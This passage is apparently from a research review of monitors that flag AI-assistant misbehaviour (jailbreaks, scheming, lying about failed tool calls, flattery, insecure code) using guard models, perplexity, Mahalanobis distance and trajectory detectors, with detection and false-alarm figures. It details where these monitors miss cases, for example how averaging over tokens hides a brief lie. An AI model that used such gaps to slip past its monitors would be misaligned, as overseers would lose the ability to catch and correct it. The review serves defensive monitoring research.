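The average detection rate rises from 39% to 45%, but this includes the familiar unsafe conversations. On the seven held-out tests alone, it rises from 31% to 39%, with most of the improvement coming from jailbreaks and scheming. The best combination still misses about 98% or more of the cases in each of the two tool tests and the insecure-code test.

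The other two detectors helped less. The ensemble averaged 37.1% over all eight rows, below a single guard model, because its members' scores were highly correlated. Adding the instruction-following model's estimate of its own certainty to the guard score gave 41.2%.

### How large the gain is

Feng and colleagues compare the gain from adding both detectors with the gain from using a larger guard model. A 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 with both detectors averaged 36.7% over the eight rows, while a guard model about 20 times larger averaged 36.0% alone. For Gemma 2, however, the smallest model with both detectors averaged 34.8%, while the largest guard model averaged 40.4% alone. Adding both detectors to the largest model raised its average by only 0.4 points. Feng and colleagues suspect that their training settings didn't suit that model.

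Allowing more false alarms also lets a model catch more. With the limit on false alarms for familiar conversations at 2% instead of 1%, the Gemma guard model with 9 billion parameters caught an average of 44.1% without any OOD detector. It caught slightly more with both detectors at the 1% limit.

Training on more kinds of misbehaviour helped more than adding both detectors. For each test, Feng and colleagues trained a guard model on the original data plus the other six tests. These models caught an average of 52% on the tests left out of their training, compared with 39% for the original guard model with both detectors. Some of that gain comes from similarities between tests, such as the two involving tools. The insecure-code result was also still only 1.9%. Still, developers who can collect new examples of misbehaviour should probably do that first, then use OOD detection for misbehaviour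 those examples don't cover.

### Why so many cases get through

Averaging over tokens explains much of perplexity's weakness on the tool tests. Suppose a conversation has 500 tokens and a perplexity of 5. If the assistant uses ten tokens to lie about a failed function, and the probability of each falls from 0.2 to 0.002, the perplexity rises only to 5.5. Flattery usually spans a whole response. If 100 tokens each fall from 0.2 to 0.05, the perplexity rises to 6.6, even though each of these tokens is less surprising than those in the lie.

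Averaging also weakens Mahalanobis distance. When Feng and colleagues averaged the guard model's activations over all tokens instead of using the last token, the combined monitor's result fell from 44.8% to 39.3%, barely above the guard model alone. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) replaced averaging with a method that uses information from individual tokens. The FPR95 fell from 28% to 5% on a summarisation task, but only from 77% to 70% on translation.

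The guard model's features also limit detection. Feng and colleagues plotted the model's activations and found that familiar conversations lay mostly along one line, from safe to unsafe. They report that Mahalanobis distance helped most on the tests farthest from this line, such as insecure code, but this is true only of relative gains. For the largest Qwen model, the share of insecure code caught rose from 0% to 3.2%, while the share of jailbreaks caught rose from 32% to 54%. Feng and colleagues also note that a model can lose distinctions that didn't matter in its training. Li and colleagues make a similar criticism of detectors built on classifiers.

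### Harmless but unfamiliar conversations

The 1% limit on false alarms applies only to familiar conversations. To test unfamiliar ones, Feng and colleagues translated 500 harmless conversations into Swahili. The guard model alone flagged none of them. Adding perplexity raised the share flagged to 10.9%, and adding Mahalanobis distance raised it to 98.4%. If 5% of a chatbot's harmless conversations were unfamiliar in this way, the monitor with Mahalanobis distance would flag nearly 6% of all harmless conversations instead of 1%.

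Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the data for the Mahalanobis detector reduced its false alarms on Swahili to 7.6%, without worsening its results on the misbehaviour tests. The correction is easy, but somebody has to notice the problem first, and the next unfamiliar language or subject could cause it again. The Swahili set contains no harmful conversations, so this test doesn't measure whether the corrected detector would still catch harmful conversations in Swahili.

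Ganguly and colleagues' detector, T3, identifies possible threats based only on how much a prompt differs from the about 40,000 harmless prompts it learned from. It turns each prompt into vectors with three text-embedding models and compares it with its nearest neighbours. On OffensEval, a collection of offensive tweets, T3 reached an AUROC of 0.994. But the harmless examples were instructions to an assistant, so T3 may partly have been distinguishing tweets from instructions. On BeaverTails and XSTest, two sets of harmful prompts closer to ordinary requests, it scored only 0.61 and 0.58, while a guard model called DuoGuard scored 0.85 and 0.84.

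T3 also did well on harmful text in more than a dozen languages, but its harmless examples were in English, so these tests don't show whether it would accept a harmless question in another language. When Ganguly and colleagues used the preferred responses in a dataset of paired chatbot replies as the safe examples and the rejected ones as harmful, no method, including T3, did much better than chance. Many of the "safe" replies contained profanity, and some pairs differed by a single word.

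### Agents that use tools

A language-model agent works through a task in steps, calling tools such as a search engine or an email program. The sequence can be anomalous even if each step looks normal. *TrajAD* (2026) notes a shortage of datasets that contrast normal runs with anomalous ones, so researchers often create the anomalies themselves.

In *Trajectory Guard*, Advani (2026) had GPT-5 insert one to three wrong steps into normal runs, such as a search for new apps in the middle of a request about a phone contract. Three standard detectors used the average of the steps' embeddings, which again hid the wrong steps, and got F1 scores of 0.53, 0.55 and 0.69. (F1 combines the share of anomalies caught with the share of alarms that are correct.) Flagging every run in this test would score about 0.63, which is better than two of the three detectors.

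Advani's own detector reads the steps in order. One part learns whether a sequence suits the task, and another learns to reconstruct normal sequences. It scored 0.92, though it did worse on runs of more than ten steps. Its threshold was set using anomalies that GPT-5 had also made, which probably helped its score. On two outside collections of failed or unsafe runs, it caught 86% and 92%, but neither collection contains normal runs, so these results don't measure false alarms.

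Monitors that look for particular errors can also lose much of their value with unfamiliar tools. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes a detector for tool calls that use the wrong tool or contain unsupported details. In a test with unfamiliar tools, only 27% of failed runs contained either error. The others failed for different reasons, such as malformed calls or invented tools, so even a perfect version of the detector would have missed most failures. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) covers tools that fail without an error message. Its learned checks on the tools' results became less accurate outside the vocabulary they were learned from.

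If enough past runs are available, a monitor can be trained to predict failure directly, as SAFE does for robots. In *Dream2Discern*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained such a monitor for teams of agents, using runs with known outcomes. Editing old runs to make more training data was unreliable. When they changed a step in failed runs and let the agents continue, 86% of the verified continuations succeeded, so the old labels no longer applied to them. Instead, they trained the monitor under small temporary changes to its weights that made the recorded runs harder to classify. The monitor reached a weighted accuracy above 90% on two benchmarks, up to 11 points better than the best existing monitor. Unlike an OOD detector, it needs examples of failure, and it may miss kinds of failure absent from its training runs.
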